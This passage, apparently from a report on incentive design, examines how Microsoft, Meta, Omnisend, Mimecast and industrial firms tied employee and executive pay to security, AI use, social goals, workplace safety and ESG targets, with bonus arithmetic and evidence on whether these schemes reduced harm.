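Microsoft disclosed much less about the consequences. Core priorities are a factor in bonuses, but GeekWire reported that the company did not specify how much the new one could change anyone's pay. Hogan promised in her memo to recognise people for their impact, but did not mention promotion. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, published later in 2024, called security "a dimension of rewards decisions across the Company", but did not include its weight in those decisions.

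An engineer therefore couldn't tell whether good security work would make up for a late launch, whether careless work would lower her rating, or whether the people deciding on her promotion would see her security goal. Microsoft had been more precise about a reward unrelated to security. A week before the memo, it had promised employees a one-off cash award worth 10 to 25 percent of their annual bonus.

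Companies have reasons not to specify how much security or AI use counts in a review. Security matters more in some jobs than in others, and a manager's judgement may be harder to game than a formula. Companies don't usually publish a weight for launches either, but employees have seen colleagues promoted for them. With a new criterion, employees have to guess how much it counts, and many will wait to see whether anyone gains or loses by it.

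### Security in the chief executive's bonus

US companies must publish how they pay their top executives, so Nadella's incentives are much better documented than an engineer's. In the year to June 2024, Microsoft disclosed the Midnight Blizzard attack and the government panel criticised its culture. The company's formula would still have paid Nadella a cash bonus of $10.66 million, or 142 percent of his target. The board paid him $5.2 million instead because Nadella had proposed a reduction, citing the cybersecurity changes that the company needed to make. The other four executives in Microsoft's pay table received their full bonuses.

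Microsoft then added security to the formula. The table shows Nadella's target pay for the year to June 2025, calculated from the percentages and awards in Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before their annual vote.

| Part of pay | Target | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | 4.2% |
| Bonus for revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 8.8% |
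| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Bonus for products, customers and other stakeholders | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Bonus for culture | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Stock award | $50 million | 83.3% |

The board can score each of the last three bonus categories at up to 200 percent. A score of zero for security would have put Nadella's bonus $750,000 below target, about a seventh of what he gave up in 2024. The board scored him at 140 percent, which added $300,000.

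Security counts for much less than financial performance in Nadella's pay, although Microsoft has written that linking leaders' pay to security gives it "the same level of importance as growth, innovation, and financial performance". Financial results have seven times the weight of security in his cash bonus, and his much larger stock award depends on revenue growth in four areas and on how Microsoft's shares perform against the S&P 500 index. A serious breach could still cost him money by lowering the share price, but a delayed product could do the same.

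The board justified the 140 percent score mostly by effort. It credited Nadella with devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the Secure Future Initiative, making progress under all six headings, working with European governments, and helping more than 700 rural hospitals with their security. It did not cite the number of breaches or the damage they caused. Adding security left his average score for non-financial performance unchanged at 151.67 percent. This is a coincidence, but it shows that adding a category does not necessarily make an assessment stricter.

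### Activity and results

Most of Microsoft's figures on employees measure participation. About 99 percent completed the compulsory security training, which takes 90 minutes a year, and satisfaction with it rose. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*, which summarises a progress report from April 2025, adds that 50,000 employees had taken part in the company's Security Academy and that all 14 deputy security chiefs had listed and ranked the risks in their areas. These figures show that employees heard the message, but an engineer can finish the training and still write unsafe code.

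The engineering measures are more relevant because they close routes that attackers use. By May 2024, Microsoft had made a second proof of identity the default in more than a million of its own tenants (separate accounts in its cloud) and had removed 730,000 applications that were out of date or below its new standards. Both steps came before Hogan's memo, so the change to reviews can't have caused them.

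After the memo, Microsoft also moved 28,000 employees with sensitive tasks to locked-down virtual computers in November 2024. The following April, it was still dividing its network into small sections to stop an intruder in one from reaching the rest, and had labelled only 20 percent of its own internet addresses for this purpose. It was also still improving the protection of signing keys, the kind of key that Storm-0558 had used to get into the mailboxes.

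Microsoft reported two results that are closer to an effect on harm. It said that new policies and detection methods had helped stop $4 billion in attempted fraud, but that total rises when criminals try more often, and it leaves out the fraud that succeeded. Microsoft also said that "secret hygiene", or keeping passwords and access keys out of stored code, had improved because of the link to executive pay. This would be easy to check, since a company can count the passwords exposed in its code every month, but Microsoft gave no figures.

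Better evidence would include the number of successful intrusions each year, how long the intruders went unnoticed and how many accounts they reached. But serious breaches are too rare to show quickly whether new security measures work. If a company suffers two a year on average and new measures halve that rate, the chance of a year without any rises only from 14 to 37 percent. A single year with or without a breach would therefore be weak evidence.

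Microsoft's customers suffered another serious attack in July 2025, when hackers broke into organisations in several countries through flaws in SharePoint, the company's software for sharing documents. An earlier patch had not fully fixed these flaws. Dangerous weaknesses therefore remained almost a year after the memo, though we can't tell from this attack how many others would have succeeded without the Secure Future Initiative.

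Even if breaches clearly fell, it would be hard to tell how much performance reviews had contributed. Microsoft introduced the security priority for all employees within a few months, so there was no comparison group. Around the same time, it also changed executive pay, appointed deputy security chiefs and reassigned engineers. The reassignment probably had more effect than the review form because it gave people time for the work, which the engineers Repenning and Sterman studied did not have.

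### Has the priority lasted?

More than a year after the memo, Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) still named security as one of the company's three core business priorities, alongside quality and AI innovation. That doesn't show whether every employee still had to record a security goal in 2026.

Nadella's total pay for the year to June 2026 fell by about 6 percent to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that weaker revenue from Xbox games had reduced Nadella's cash bonus.

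Microsoft's history gives some reason to doubt that such priorities last. Bill Gates made security a company-wide priority in 2002 with the Trustworthy Computing initiative, yet 22 years later the government panel found Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Nadella's bonus formula also shows how quickly a company can play down a criterion. In 2024 one of its categories was called "Culture, Diversity & Sustainability". The following year the category was called "Culture", and its "diversity and inclusion" indicator had become "inclusion". Diversity and inclusion was also one of the two existing core priorities in employees' reviews when Microsoft added security.

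### AI use becomes a criterion

Companies were at least as quick to add AI use to reviews. *Your AI Use Is a Performance Metric Now* (Rumage, 2026) reports that by March 2026, Microsoft was asking employees to quantify their use of AI tools, and the head of its developer division had called using AI "no longer optional". Meta had made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation, and Google had begun to consider AI use in that year's reviews. Amazon and Salesforce also measured how far employees had adopted AI.

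Executives added AI use to performance reviews while many employees doubted its benefits. Rumage cites a study by Betterworks in which more than 80 percent of executives required or encouraged AI use, but only 16 percent of employees used it regularly or felt they understood their company's plans for it. In a survey by Section, an AI consultancy, more than 40 percent of executives said that AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of employees outside management said it saved them less than two hours a week or no time at all.

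These companies evidently added AI use to performance reviews without waiting for a reliable measure of its benefits or for their employees to agree. An executive who refuses to add harm reduction without a perfect measure is holding it to a stricter standard than these companies set for AI use.

### Counting tokens

AI use is easy to measure because the software records every request. Managers can see how many tokens each person has used and how much of their code an AI tool wrote. Rumage reports that OpenAI and Shopify have encouraged programmers to compete on internal leaderboards of AI use, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". A programmer could climb such a leaderboard by having a model rewrite the same file repeatedly, which would make the count useless as a sign of skill, as Goodhart's law predicts.

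There is little public evidence of how often employees inflate their AI usage. Rumage warns about "workslop", error-ridden work that an employee produces quickly with AI and a manager then has to sort out, but gives no example of inflated usage. The best indication is Meta's September guidance on token counts. According to 龙's Chinese headline, Meta explicitly rejected "刷Token", or padding one's token count. Managers had presumably seen or expected this, but the guidance doesn't show how common it was.

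Padding a count wastes money and makes reviews less accurate. When the count is meant to measure harm reduction, padding it could also be dangerous. If a company counted safety tests, engineers could run thousands of easy ones, and senior leaders might wrongly conclude from the rising total that a product was safe to release.

### Rewarding results instead of use

Omnisend, a Lithuanian marketing software company, first tried games, videos and monthly "AI days" to get employees to use AI. Its head of AI operations, Bernard Meyer, told Lazzaro (2026), in *Reward or threat?*, that this had produced activity and productivity but not necessarily any impact. In early 2026 the company began to offer an extra raise each quarter to people who could show at least one of the following:

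- a meaningful saving of time or money
- better quality, or an improvement in a business metric
- a way of working that colleagues or other teams had adopted

In the first quarter, just over half of the 246 employees qualified, and their raises ranged from 2 to 4 percent. The finance team aimed to automate 36 percent of its invoice processing and reached as much as 85 percent. Everyone involved received the raise, so the company didn't have to divide the credit. Several engineers qualified by improving workflows that other teams then adopted.

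The results of using AI are harder to judge than whether employees use it. Omnisend's chief executive, Rytis Lauris, called measuring AI's business impact "honestly really difficult", especially for product managers, because engineers carry out their plans. For product managers, the company settled on what Lauris called an "objective subjective measurement". Each manager decides who on their team qualifies and how much they get, so a generous manager could reward small improvements.

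The scheme could also become expensive, because a raise continues after the quarter in which an employee earned it. Someone who received a 3 percent raise four quarters in a row would be earning 12.6 percent more by the end of the year. If half the staff received 3 percent every quarter, total salaries would grow by about 6 percent a year on top of ordinary raises. A company that wanted to reward harm reduction for many years might prefer one-off bonuses.

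Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, also considers AI in reviews but gives employees no credit for how much they use it or how much time it saves them. Tim Seamans, its vice president of AI acceleration, told Stoller that the company looks at the value people create and how they rethink their work (*Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, 2026). It bases bonuses partly on company-wide results.

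Even so, Mimecast's managers receive regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency. About half of the employees have set AI goals, and one of Stoller's examples is earning a certificate, which is also a measure of activity. Employees who know their manager sees the usage figures will probably try to keep them high, whatever the official criterion is. A company that tells engineers it won't judge them by the number of near misses they report should also leave that number out of the documents managers use in calibration.

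### Three differences between the criteria

AI use spread as a performance review criterion under unusually favourable conditions. Security had some of the same advantages at Microsoft, but a criterion on harm to users would have fewer.

| | AI use | Security at Microsoft | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of counting | Software records every use | Training and repairs are easy to count, but serious breaches are rare | Companies can sample common harms but can barely measure rare ones |
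| Link to profit | Companies expect savings, and several of them sell AI | Customers may leave after a breach | Weak when the people harmed aren't customers |
| Support from the top | Executives want a return on large investments | The chief executive ordered it after government criticism | Often depends on a scandal, a law or a committed leader |

The weak link to profit is probably the most serious of these problems. Microsoft sells security products to more than a million customers, so a breach damages its reputation with them. The children in the clips on Ana's video app pay nothing and may not use it, so a better measure of their distress wouldn't give the company a financial reason to reward her.

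Outside pressure can give a company a reason to change its performance reviews. Before Microsoft changed its reviews, the government panel had publicly criticised the company's culture and called for senior leaders to be accountable, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had answered questions from a congressional committee. Wang and colleagues' interviewees described a similar effect on responsible AI. A regulator that wants to influence reviews could ask a company how it assesses harm reduction in them, as well as what went wrong in a particular incident.

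### Designing a criterion for harm reduction

A company that copied Microsoft's approach should make the role-specific part compulsory for engineers. A promise to care about users is general enough to fit every job, so it wouldn't commit anyone to specific work. An engineer on a speech-recognition team could instead agree to find the group of speakers with the highest error rate and reduce that rate by a fifth. She should be able to replace this goal during the year if she discovers a more serious harm.

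The company should also state how much the criterion counts, and 10 percent may be too little. If Meta used the 10 percent weight and the scoring scale from Nadella's bonus, the senior engineer with a target bonus of $33,000 would gain $1,320 by raising her harm-reduction score from 100 to 140 percent. Moving from an Excellent to an Outstanding rating at Meta would gain her $28,050, so she would do better to spend any spare time on earning that rating.

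The multitask model leads to a similar conclusion. In Ana's worked example, prevention had to be paid at a rate of 0.2 to offset a rate of 0.8 for shipping. If prevention counted for 10 percent of her reward and shipping for 90 percent, and both scores responded equally to effort, the rate for prevention would be about 0.09, and her prevention would fall from 0.27 to 0.12. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions, but a company could estimate its own by asking engineers how they would divide their time under different weights.

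Adding a criterion also means employees have to divide their time among more goals. If a company tracks an engineer's AI use and also sets her a harm-reduction goal, she may have to choose between generating code quickly, which raises her usage figures the same day, and checking it slowly for faults that might never have hurt anyone. The two criteria would conflict less if the company gave credit for using AI to find harm, such as searching its app for harmful clips that human reviewers had missed.

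A company could adapt Omnisend's rules for this purpose with few changes. An engineer might earn the extra payment by reducing a measured harm, repairing a serious fault or building a safety test that other teams adopt. Everyone who contributed would share it, as the finance team did, and someone outside their team could check the evidence. Because the payment would be separate from the ordinary review, the company could try it for a year without rewriting its job ladder.

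## Facebook's 2019 bonus for progress on social issues

In February 2019, Facebook made its company multiplier, the part of the bonus that all employees share, depend partly on progress on "major social issues". Omnisend, by contrast, rewarded the individuals who could show a result. Facebook did not change its individual ratings, although former employees had blamed those ratings for some of the company's problems only weeks earlier.

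### Ratings and bonuses before the change

In January 2019, CNBC reported that more than a dozen former Facebook employees criticised how the company ranked its staff. According to a summary by Towson University, they said the ranking pushed people to ship features that raised engagement without fully considering the long-term effects on users or their privacy. Complex (2019) reports that they also said the reviews caused a crunch twice a year and did nothing to make senior leaders aware of how unhappy staff were.

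Managers sorted employees into seven categories and enforced a fairly strict quota or limit for each, according to Boese, a blogger who summarised the report. Fewer than 5 percent of staff could receive the top rating and about 35 percent the rating "Exceeds". Engineers therefore competed for a limited number of good ratings, and a manager could easily have defended a feature with a measured rise in engagement in calibration. HR Dive reports that former employees also said senior managers had the final say and open critics had short careers. An engineer who objected to a popular feature could therefore expect to be at a disadvantage both in the competition for ratings and with senior managers.

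A "meets most" rating sounds acceptable but meant underperformance. One former employee told Business Insider (2019) that they had never met anyone who stayed at Facebook after getting it twice in a row. Facebook denied that two such ratings led to a performance improvement plan, and disputed that its process was stack ranking. Interviews with about a dozen former employees can't show how Facebook's 36,000 employees saw the system, but their account of engagement features matches what the multitask model would predict.

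The company multiplier also rewarded user growth, more sharing by users and better products, which were among its six factors, according to *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019). The Irish Times (2019) also mentions revenue and savings from greater efficiency.

### Four goals without weights

Mark Zuckerberg announced the new criteria at a staff meeting on 5 February 2019, and they applied from the first half of that year. The multiplier would now depend on how well Facebook did four things:

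- made progress on the major social issues facing the internet and the company
- built new products that improved people's lives
- built its own business by supporting the businesses that relied on it
- communicated more openly about what it was doing

Facebook said it wanted to give people a reason to keep making progress on social issues. It did not assign weights to the goals and let a board committee decide the score. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, told Lev-Ram that there was no easy formula for measuring progress and that this would be "our first time figuring this out".

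The term "social issues" was broad. In Facebook's *Q4 18 earnings call transcript* (2019), Zuckerberg discussed both an independent body to hear appeals against the company's content decisions and end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Encryption protects privacy but makes it harder for a company to find bullying or abuse in private messages. An engineer who had to choose between protecting privacy and finding abuse could not learn from the goal which one counted as progress.

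Entrepreneur's *Facebook Is Going to Start Handing Out Employee Bonuses* explains that only the company part of the bonus formula changed. An engineer who spent the year fighting misinformation would therefore get the same company multiplier as one who spent it on advertising. Some headlines gave the impression that Facebook would pay individuals for good deeds, including Entrepreneur's, which promises bonuses to employees "if they help the company achieve 'social good'".

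### What the social goal was worth to one engineer

Newton, in *How Facebook is changing employee bonuses to focus on social progress*, worked through an example. An employee with a salary of $150,000, a target of 15 percent and an ordinary rating would receive:

**$150,000 × 15% × 1 × 1 = $22,500**

If the company did well and its multiplier rose to 1.25, the bonus would be $28,125, or $5,625 more. Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020) shows that the company paid bonuses twice a year and multiplied the percentages, so Newton is wrong to call this a quarterly bonus and to tell readers to add the percentages. Adding them would give this employee 215 percent of her salary. Newton's dollar figures are correct for a full year's bonus, which the employee would receive in two payments, each based on $75,000 of earnings.

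Facebook did not publish the weights of its four goals, so any dollar figure for the social goal depends on an assumption. If all four counted equally and the company did equally well on each, the social goal would account for a quarter of the $5,625, or about $1,400. The company multiplier for executives was 1.1 in both halves of 2019, and at that level the social goal would have been worth about $560 to Newton's employee.

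The table compares these sums with what she could gain from a better individual rating, assuming that her individual multipliers were the same as those Facebook published for its executives.

| Change | Extra bonus for the year |
|---|---|
| Company multiplier rises from 1 to 1.25 | $5,625 |
| Social goal's share of that rise | $1,406 |
| Social goal's share at the 2019 multiplier of 1.1 | $563 |
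| Her own multiplier rises from 1 to 1.25 | $5,625 |
| Her own multiplier rises from 1 to 2 | $22,500 |

She would receive the $1,406 even if she did nothing about social issues, because it depended on the work of nearly 36,000 people. If everyone contributed equally to the score, her own effort would earn her about four cents. An engineer who contributed a thousand times as much as the average colleague would earn only $39 for that effort. In the multitask model, the new goal barely raised p, the rate of pay for preventing harm.

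The growth targets that Facebook removed can't have given one engineer much reason to chase engagement either, because user growth had been one of six factors in a multiplier that everyone shared. If pay was pushing engineers towards engagement, it was mostly through their individual ratings, which the change didn't affect.

Even a tiny reward per engineer can be expensive for the company. If all 36,000 employees had earned Newton's example salary, a reward of $1,406 each would have cost Facebook about $50 million. Facebook could have used that sum to award 1,000 engineers $50,000 each for harm-reducing work.

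A strict committee could have made the goal matter more by punishing failure. With equal weights, a score of zero on social issues and 125 percent on the other three goals would give a company multiplier of about 0.94. Newton's employee would then receive $21,094 instead of $28,125, a loss of about $7,000. She couldn't have done much to prevent the cut, but its size would have made thousands of employees ask their leaders what had gone wrong.

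### A signal to managers

Even a small, shared reward can influence decisions, because people learn from it what their leaders want. A manager might approve a safety project more readily if it served one of the company's four official goals, and an engineer could cite the goal when asking for time. But Facebook didn't say which goal came first when two conflicted, whereas Satya Nadella later told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features.

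The signal should have been strongest for executives, who set team targets and decide how many people work on safety. Their bonuses were larger, but so was the rest of their pay. The ten points above target earned Schroepfer about $118,000 in 2019, when Facebook also granted him stock with an initial value of $20 million. Zuckerberg, who controlled the company, took a $1 salary and no bonus, so the new criteria did not affect his pay.

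Former employees disagreed about how much the change mattered. Of three whom Newton asked, one called it "a big deal", another said it was meaningful and the third said it was "not that meaningful". A fourth, whom Newton quotes from another reporter's article, thought it would definitely change things because most teams made decisions by testing the effect on their metrics. This person feared "politics and infighting" if Facebook didn't provide some measurable standard for social progress. The prediction depended on teams having to give up their metrics, which a change to the company multiplier didn't require.

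### How the board scored the goals

Newton asked what score employees would get if revenue soared while democracy collapsed in Germany. The company's later proxy statements partly answer this by reporting the executives' company multiplier and the board committee's reasons for it. The table is based on the 2020 statement and on Meta's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) and *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

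| Period | Company multiplier | What the committee said it considered |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2019 | 110% | Results on all four goals, plus business, engineering and product achievements |
| Second half of 2019 | 110% | The same |
| First half of 2021 | 110% | The privacy programme, new products, business performance and reputation |
| Second half of 2021 | 100% | Regulatory duties, investment in privacy, safety and security, new products, business performance and rebranding |
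| 2023 | 150% | Product launches, growth, engagement and revenue |
| 2025 | 115% | Revenue, growth, engagement, wearable devices and the hiring of AI staff |

The bonus of Andrew Bosworth, who succeeded Schroepfer, implies a multiplier of 125 percent for 2024. Staff multipliers may have differed from the executives' in some years.

In 2021, the committee's reasons included privacy and safety, but it credited the company with "efforts to invest" in them and cited no reduction in harm. Microsoft's board later justified Nadella's security score in much the same way. For 2023 and 2025, the committee said it had considered all four goals, but none of the achievements it named was progress on a social issue.

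The committee could have cited progress on social issues when it explained the 150 percent score. The proxy statement that reports the score also reports that hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11 percent of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.01–0.02 percent in the last quarter of 2023. Meta therefore had a measure of a major social issue, and it had improved. The committee may have counted this improvement without mentioning it, but an employee who read the explanation would have learned that launches and revenue earned a high score.

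The lowest score in the table, 100 percent, is for the half-year when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, released thousands of internal documents about harm on Facebook and Instagram. The score fell ten points from the previous half-year, a drop that would have cost Newton's employee $1,125. The committee didn't mention the documents, so the timing may be a coincidence. The multiplier had also dropped around the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, before Facebook had a social goal.

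### What became of the goal

Facebook kept the goal through at least 2025 but changed the wording. In the second half of 2019 it added "including privacy, safety, and security", and the board committee approved this version again in March 2022. By 2023 the goal had become "Make progress on societal issues related to our business". It no longer mentions a specific harm, and a committee could apply it to almost anything.

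Since 2023, Meta's executive bonuses have depended only on the company multiplier, and in 2025 Meta raised the executives' target bonus from 75 to 200 percent of salary. A ten-point change in the multiplier now changes Bosworth's bonus by about $200,000. The societal goal could therefore influence executives more than it did in 2019, if the committee were willing to lower the score when Meta failed to meet the goal.

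For other employees, individual ratings came to matter more. In March 2023, Fortune reported that Meta planned to review staff more often and reduce bonus payments. With the cut in the "meets most" multiplier from 85 to 65 percent, an employee with that rating and a target bonus of $22,500 would lose $4,500 a year, eight times what the social goal was worth to her in 2019.

### Engagement targets inside teams

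The change in the bonus didn't stop teams from setting their own targets. In *Facebook Is Still Prioritizing Scale Over Safety*, a former product manager describes a team that kept sending people notifications about anything at all to get them to sign back in. The team knew this would annoy users, but it helped the team hit its metric. The same person recalled a senior official who was extremely worried because people were opening the app 12 times a day instead of the usual 14. Either story may predate February 2019, so they are better evidence of how targets worked than of what the new bonus failed to change.

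Arturo Béjar's account is easier to date because he returned to Instagram in 2019, the year of the change. If senior executives' reviews removed goals based on users' experience of harm, as he recalled, a team could work for a company with an official social goal and still have no target for reducing harm. Instagram did later put more resources into measuring harm.

In 2021, Haugen made the broader accusation that the company's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but put "their astronomical profits before people" (quoted in PRI's *Calibrate Pay to External Costs at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). The PRI page is part of an investor campaign to make executives' pay reflect the costs that Meta imposes on others. Meta opposed the idea and said that its pay programme already supported the company's priorities. Haugen's accusation was about leaders' decisions, so it isn't evidence of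 how managers rated engineers who reduced harm.

Meta can cite the fall in hate speech and its spending on safety. By the time Facebook announced the bonus in 2019, Lev-Ram reported, more than 30,000 people, including contractors, were working on safety and security, up from 10,000 a couple of years before. That increase came before the bonus, so the bonus can't have caused it.

### No comparison group

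Facebook changed the multiplier for everyone at once, so there was no group of employees still on the old criteria to compare with. Around the same time, Facebook was preparing a new privacy programme to comply with an order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, and would have had to do so whatever it paid its staff. Better detection software could also have reduced the prevalence of hate speech.

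The published measures don't allow a good comparison over time either. The hate-speech figures in the 2024 proxy statement start in the third quarter of 2020, about a year and a half after the bonus changed. Meta gives a longer record for the share of removed hate speech that it found before anyone reported it. That share rose from 24 percent in late 2017 to 95 percent in late 2023, but it leaves out hate speech that the company never removed, and the two end points can't show whether progress sped up in 2019.

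Differences in target bonuses could provide a weak test of whether the money itself changed behaviour. A vice president's target at Meta is five times an entry-level engineer's as a share of salary, so the same change in the company multiplier changes the vice president's bonus by five times as much relative to salary. If the money had an effect, people with higher targets should have moved further towards harm-reducing work after February 2019. But they also had more power to choose their projects and heard more from Zuckerberg, so an analyst would have trouble separating the effect of the money from the effect of his message.

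The arithmetic makes a large direct effect on one engineer's choices unlikely. The bonus could still have had an effect through executives, who might have moved staff or accepted delays because social progress had become an official goal. The best place to check for this would be Facebook's planning records from 2018 to 2020, which should show how many engineers each department assigned to safety, which targets its teams adopted, and whether anyone cited the new goal when postponing a launch.

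## Pay tied to safety and social goals in other industries

Other industries tied pay to safety before Facebook did, and some chose goals that are much easier to measure than progress on social issues. A factory can record each injury, a power company can measure its emissions, and a bank eventually finds out which loans were bad. Even so, many of these schemes have paid out without good evidence that they reduced harm.

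### Bonuses for few injuries

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) opens with this case. A site can evidently pay for a low injury rate and remain very dangerous, partly because the number of cuts and falls is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. The case doesn't prove that the bonuses contributed to the explosion.

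Employers reward workers for safety in two main ways. A rate-based programme might give each worker $100 for a year without a reported injury. A behaviour-based programme might give a gift card to a worker who points out a hazard. GAO estimated from a survey of US manufacturers that 22 percent had rate-based programmes in 2010 and 14 percent had behaviour-based ones. Both were more common in large workplaces.

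Workers can earn a rate-based bonus by having fewer injuries or by reporting fewer. Suppose a crew of 20 receives the bonus only if nobody reports an injury all year, and each worker has a 5 percent chance of getting hurt. If they report every injury, the crew has a 36 percent chance of earning the bonus. If they hide half of them, the chance rises to 60 percent, although just as many people get hurt. With a bonus of $100 each, one reported injury costs the crew $2,000, so the injured worker's 19 colleagues each have a reason to discourage reporting. Several experts GAO interviewed described this kind of peer pressure. They expected workers to hide injuries mainly when the injury was minor and the reward large.

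There is little hard evidence for this. GAO found only six American studies from 2001 to 2011 that tested safety incentives, and only two of them looked at reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on workers' own impressions. One asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplace reported injuries. Three other studies found that incentives reduced injury rates, but did not measure whether workers had also become less willing to report injuries. Only one of the six measured the two kinds of programme separately, and it found that behaviour-based rewards lowered the injury rate and rate-based rewards had no effect.

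Researchers have trouble settling the question because they usually can't see workers' medical records, so they can't identify people who were hurt but didn't report it. The best indirect evidence in GAO's review comes from a large retail chain, where drug testing after accidents seemed to discourage workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. Like a safety bonus, a drug test gives workers a personal reason not to report an injury.

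Customers can unintentionally encourage rate-based programmes by asking a manufacturer for its injury rate before they sign a contract. GAO estimated that 38 percent of the manufacturers whose customers asked had rate-based programmes, compared with 13 percent of contract manufacturers whose customers didn't. Both estimates are imprecise, and customers may ask more often in dangerous trades. But if buyers of AI systems began to ask for incident counts, their suppliers would have a similar reason to reward low counts.

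### What the safety regulator allows

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses employers' injury records to choose which workplaces to inspect, so hidden injuries mislead the regulator too. In March 2012, OSHA warned that rewards for low injury numbers might break its rules against retaliation, according to Bracewell's *Employer Safety Incentive Programs Might be Unlawful*. In 2016, it suggested that safety incentive programmes were generally suspect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018).

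OSHA softened its position in October 2018 with a memo to its regional offices, *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (Stille, 2018). The memo always permits rewards for reporting hazards and near misses. It also permits an employer to withhold a bonus because somebody reported an injury, but only if the employer has taken adequate precautions to make sure employees feel free to report. A promise not to retaliate may not be enough when people would lose a substantial reward by reporting. Stille suggests that employers who tie bonuses to injury rates also reward people for finding unsafe conditions, train them on their right to report and measure how willing they are to report.

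The rewards OSHA has recommended are small. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists T-shirts for safety committee members, modest prizes for suggestions and a party when everyone has completed safety training. These schemes give workers no reason to hide an injury, though workers could still make trivial suggestions to improve their record.

An AI company could copy the rewards for reporting hazards and change little about them. It could reward Ana for reporting the humiliating clips even if her ranking model had helped to spread them, so that she could protect the children without hurting her record.

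Bonuses for low incident counts suit AI companies less well. They can work only if someone who doesn't earn the bonus is likely to discover the harm. A worker with a broken leg ends up in hospital, but an engineer who notices a fault in the training data may be the only person who knows about it. An employer can look for concealment by comparing injuries that are easy to hide with those that aren't. If reports of sprains fall by half while hospital admissions stay the same, workers have probably stopped reporting sprains. A company that runs a video app could compare the faults engineers report with users' complaints.

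### Social and environmental goals in executive pay

Many boards have tied their executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, which range from carbon emissions to staff morale. Among the large US companies in the S&P 500, the share that do so rose from about 12 percent in 2004 to 63 percent in 2023 (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024, *ESG Overperformance?*). Most of these companies tie annual bonuses to the goals, and few tie long-term share awards to them.

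Outsiders can seldom tell what a safety or social goal in a pay plan requires. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2023) examined what 97 of the largest US companies disclosed about their chief executives' pay for 2020. About half used ESG goals, but only 27 percent of those disclosed how much pay depended on them. The share was usually 1.5 to 3 percent of total pay, slightly more than Microsoft later tied to security.

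Bebchuk and Tallarita checked whether each company had published a clear goal, the result, and enough background to show whether the goal was difficult. Only Exelon, a power company, passed all three tests. It disclosed its targets for how often and for how long customers lost power, the results, and the same figures for the two previous years. Facebook's goal on privacy, safety and security failed every test.

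Duke Energy, another power company, aimed for no more than 0.37 injuries per 100 employees and achieved 0.33. It explained that the target matched the best tenth of comparable companies, but it didn't publish its rate from the year before, so outsiders such as Bebchuk and Tallarita couldn't tell whether the target had required any improvement.

Executives hit their ESG goals far more often than their financial ones. Badawi and Bartlett compared the results that S&P 500 companies reported in 2023:

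| Result in the annual bonus | Financial goals | ESG goals |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded all | 44% | 76% |
| Missed all | 22% | 2% |

The number of ESG goals can't explain both rows, because a company with many goals would be less likely to miss them all but also less likely to meet them all. Strong ESG performance doesn't seem to explain the results either. Badawi and Bartlett found no significant link between meeting every ESG goal and an improvement in the company's ESG scores on any of the three measures they used. Shareholders also gave less support to executives' pay at companies that met all their ESG goals. Badawi and Bartlett suspect that boards set easy targets because missing one would make the company look as if it didn't care.

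Goals that leave the result to a committee's judgement are the easiest to meet. Microsoft, for example, justified part of Satya Nadella's ESG bonus by citing layoffs carried out with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees". *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study in which executives' pay varied less when more of it depended on ESG goals. The study suggests that these goals might be less ambitious than financial ones.

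Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that giving these goals more weight in executive pay wouldn't help. One reason is the multitask problem, in which rewarding people for measured goals draws their effort away from unmeasured ones. Executives might also meet a target without reducing any harm. For example, a chief executive with an emissions target could sell a polluting plant to a private buyer and keep buying its output. Similarly, an AI developer could cut its incident count by licensing a risky model to another firm that releases it.

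### When executive goals seem to work

Two larger studies are more encouraging, although neither can prove that pay caused the improvements. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2022) covers 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. Tying executives' pay to any ESG goal had no significant link with carbon emissions, but tying it specifically to emissions was associated with a fall in them. After companies adopted ESG pay, their ESG ratings rose on two of the three rating systems, but their financial performance didn't improve.

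Cohen and colleagues call these results statistically weak, and the amounts were small. At companies with ESG pay, a 1 percent cut in emissions was associated with a rise of only about 0.05 percent in executives' cash pay, or about $1,000 for an executive with $2 million in salary and bonus.

Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024), in *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, examined how companies wrote their goals. They used software to search 52,690 US pay disclosures from 2006 to 2021 for likely ESG goals, then read about 30,000 themselves. About 41 percent of schemes were explicit, which they defined as having a numerical target and a fixed formula linking the result to pay. The others used vague goals or left the payment to the board's judgement.

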